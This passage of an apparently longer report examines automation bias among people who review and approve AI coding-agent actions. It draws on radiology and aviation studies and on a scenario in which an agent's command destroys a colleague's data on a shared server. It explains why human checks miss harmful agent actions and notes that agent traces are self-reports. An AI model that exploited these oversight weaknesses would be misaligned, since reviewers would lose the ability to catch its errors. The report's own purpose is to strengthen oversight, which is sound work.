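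That seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues, whose most experienced radiologists lost 37 points. That group probably had only three members, so the result could be due to chance. But the tasks also differed in how regular their cues were, which Kahneman and Klein would consider important. Specialists have had years to learn the harmless lookalikes that appear on these scans, whereas choosing between neighbouring grades of suspicion on a mammogram is a finer judgement with less regular cues. If that explains the results, experience protects best against errors like those the reviewer has seen before.

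Both studies mainly concern wrong advice that reviewers were given. Prompt 43 also involves a missing warning, and radiologists handle missing warnings badly too. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

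Recognising the truth does not always protect a reader either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. The residents saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk, and the study scored both their rating of the image and their choice of what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, the residents still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right plan, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations. A reviewer could similarly notice the team's server in the command and still click "allow", assuming the agent had a reason.

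Training people about AI might help, though this is hard to test. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. The model gave one group sound recommendations and the other group recommendations that contained errors. Graders scored the diagnoses without knowing each doctor's group. This design measures how much bad advice harms trained doctors, but it can't show how much the training helps because there is no untrained group.

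The low-prevalence effect extends to mammograms, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that sorting cases by risk could also bias radiologists. A radiologist whose list contains an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling an image abnormal. An experienced reviewer who sees only the riskiest tenth of an agent's actions could shift in the same way, and then have a threshold poorly suited to ordinary prompts.

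### Who answers for the mistake

Professional responsibility gives people a reason to check. The developer who read every line said he did so because colleagues would ask him in meetings exactly how his code worked. Thomas Dratsch thinks people who feel accountable for their decisions should be less prone to automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This is reasonable, but his experiment did not vary how accountable the radiologists felt.

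Responsibility may also make people more willing to admit what they don't know. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, which he and Kahneman attribute partly to the personal risks of being wrong. Engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence and know whom to ask instead. At prompt 43, a reviewer who doesn't know the team's servers would do well to ask the database administrator. A lead who will have to explain the loss has more reason to ask than a contractor who leaves on Friday.

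The benefit of responsibility is limited. In the product p × d × L, it raises L, the loss that the reviewer cares about, but not d, the chance that the check finds the harm. The developer who reviewed every line of Go took responsibility for it, but d was still low. Accountable reviewers who can't find better evidence can protect themselves only by refusing more often.

Giving a person formal responsibility for an automated system does not keep them alert either. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge. Kahneman and Klein call this automation bias, though as this report uses the terms, it is closer to complacency.

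### What dual-process theory adds

The theory explains some of this. In Pennycook's version, people start to deliberate when two quick answers conflict. An experienced radiologist has her own quick answer to compare with the AI's, while a beginner may have only the AI's. That would explain why experience helps mainly when the advice is wrong. It also predicts that experts will slow down on wrong suggestions, while beginners will spend about as long on them as on right ones. The theory also explains why experienced users approve familiar actions so quickly, because practice makes a demanding task automatic.

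In other cases, dual-process theory only names the behaviour without explaining it. Calling the nurses' skill Type 1 processing doesn't explain why their intuitions are good and a stockbroker's are not. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions do explain this, and would even if there were only one kind of thinking. Calling the developers' skimming fast thinking doesn't explain it either. One developer described at length how he had concluded that watching every step "is not scalable" and built a system of written specifications to replace it. He had deliberated once about a policy, and the time and effort of checking explain his behaviour better than a failure to deliberate does.

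Two findings count against the simple view that slow thinking catches the errors fast thinking misses. Fire commanders and nurses are often right when they think fast, and the residents who switched from a correct image rating to the AI's wrong one had already done the thinking that should have prevented the error. Both findings are compatible with Evans and Stanovich's theory, but a company that adds a pause to every prompt is relying on the simple view.

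### From scans and cockpits to traces

Experience reduced the harm done by wrong advice in the radiology studies but didn't remove it, and the same is probably true when people review agent actions. The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's experiment were wrong, and the radiologists had seen only ten correct ones beforehand. A developer may see hundreds of harmless actions before a harmful one, which should strengthen the tendency to approve by default.

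Radiologists can also check the AI's suggestion against the mammogram, which the AI did not produce. Similarly, a pilot who doubts the autopilot can check the altimeter, which measures altitude independently. An agent's trace, by contrast, is largely the agent's own account of its work. For prompt 43, the nearest equivalent to an altimeter would be to show the administrator the address that separate software reads from the settings file. Her expertise would then be more useful, because she could check the address against what she knows.

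Developers have an advantage over radiologists because they can often find out more by opening a file, running the command on a copy or asking a colleague, and they can undo many mistakes. This favours people skilled in the task, who know which file to open.

Practice could give reviewers some of the harmful examples and feedback that ordinary work does not. Fire commanders learned patterns from virtual fires as well as real ones, and after the study of newborns, researchers turned the signs nurses had used into a course for new staff. A company could collect real incidents with agents, mix them with harmless actions, ask reviewers to judge each case, and then tell them the answer. At a rate of twelve harmful actions a year, thirty examples in an hour of practice would be more than two years' worth. The company would need to add new cases whenever it changed its agent, since reviewers would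 otherwise become expert in the previous model's mistakes.

Kahneman and Klein also recommend a two-minute exercise called a premortem, which suits plan approval. A team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster, and each member writes down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. If the database administrator were asked how the gift-card project had destroyed a colleague's data, they would probably think of the shared server before the agent ran any commands.
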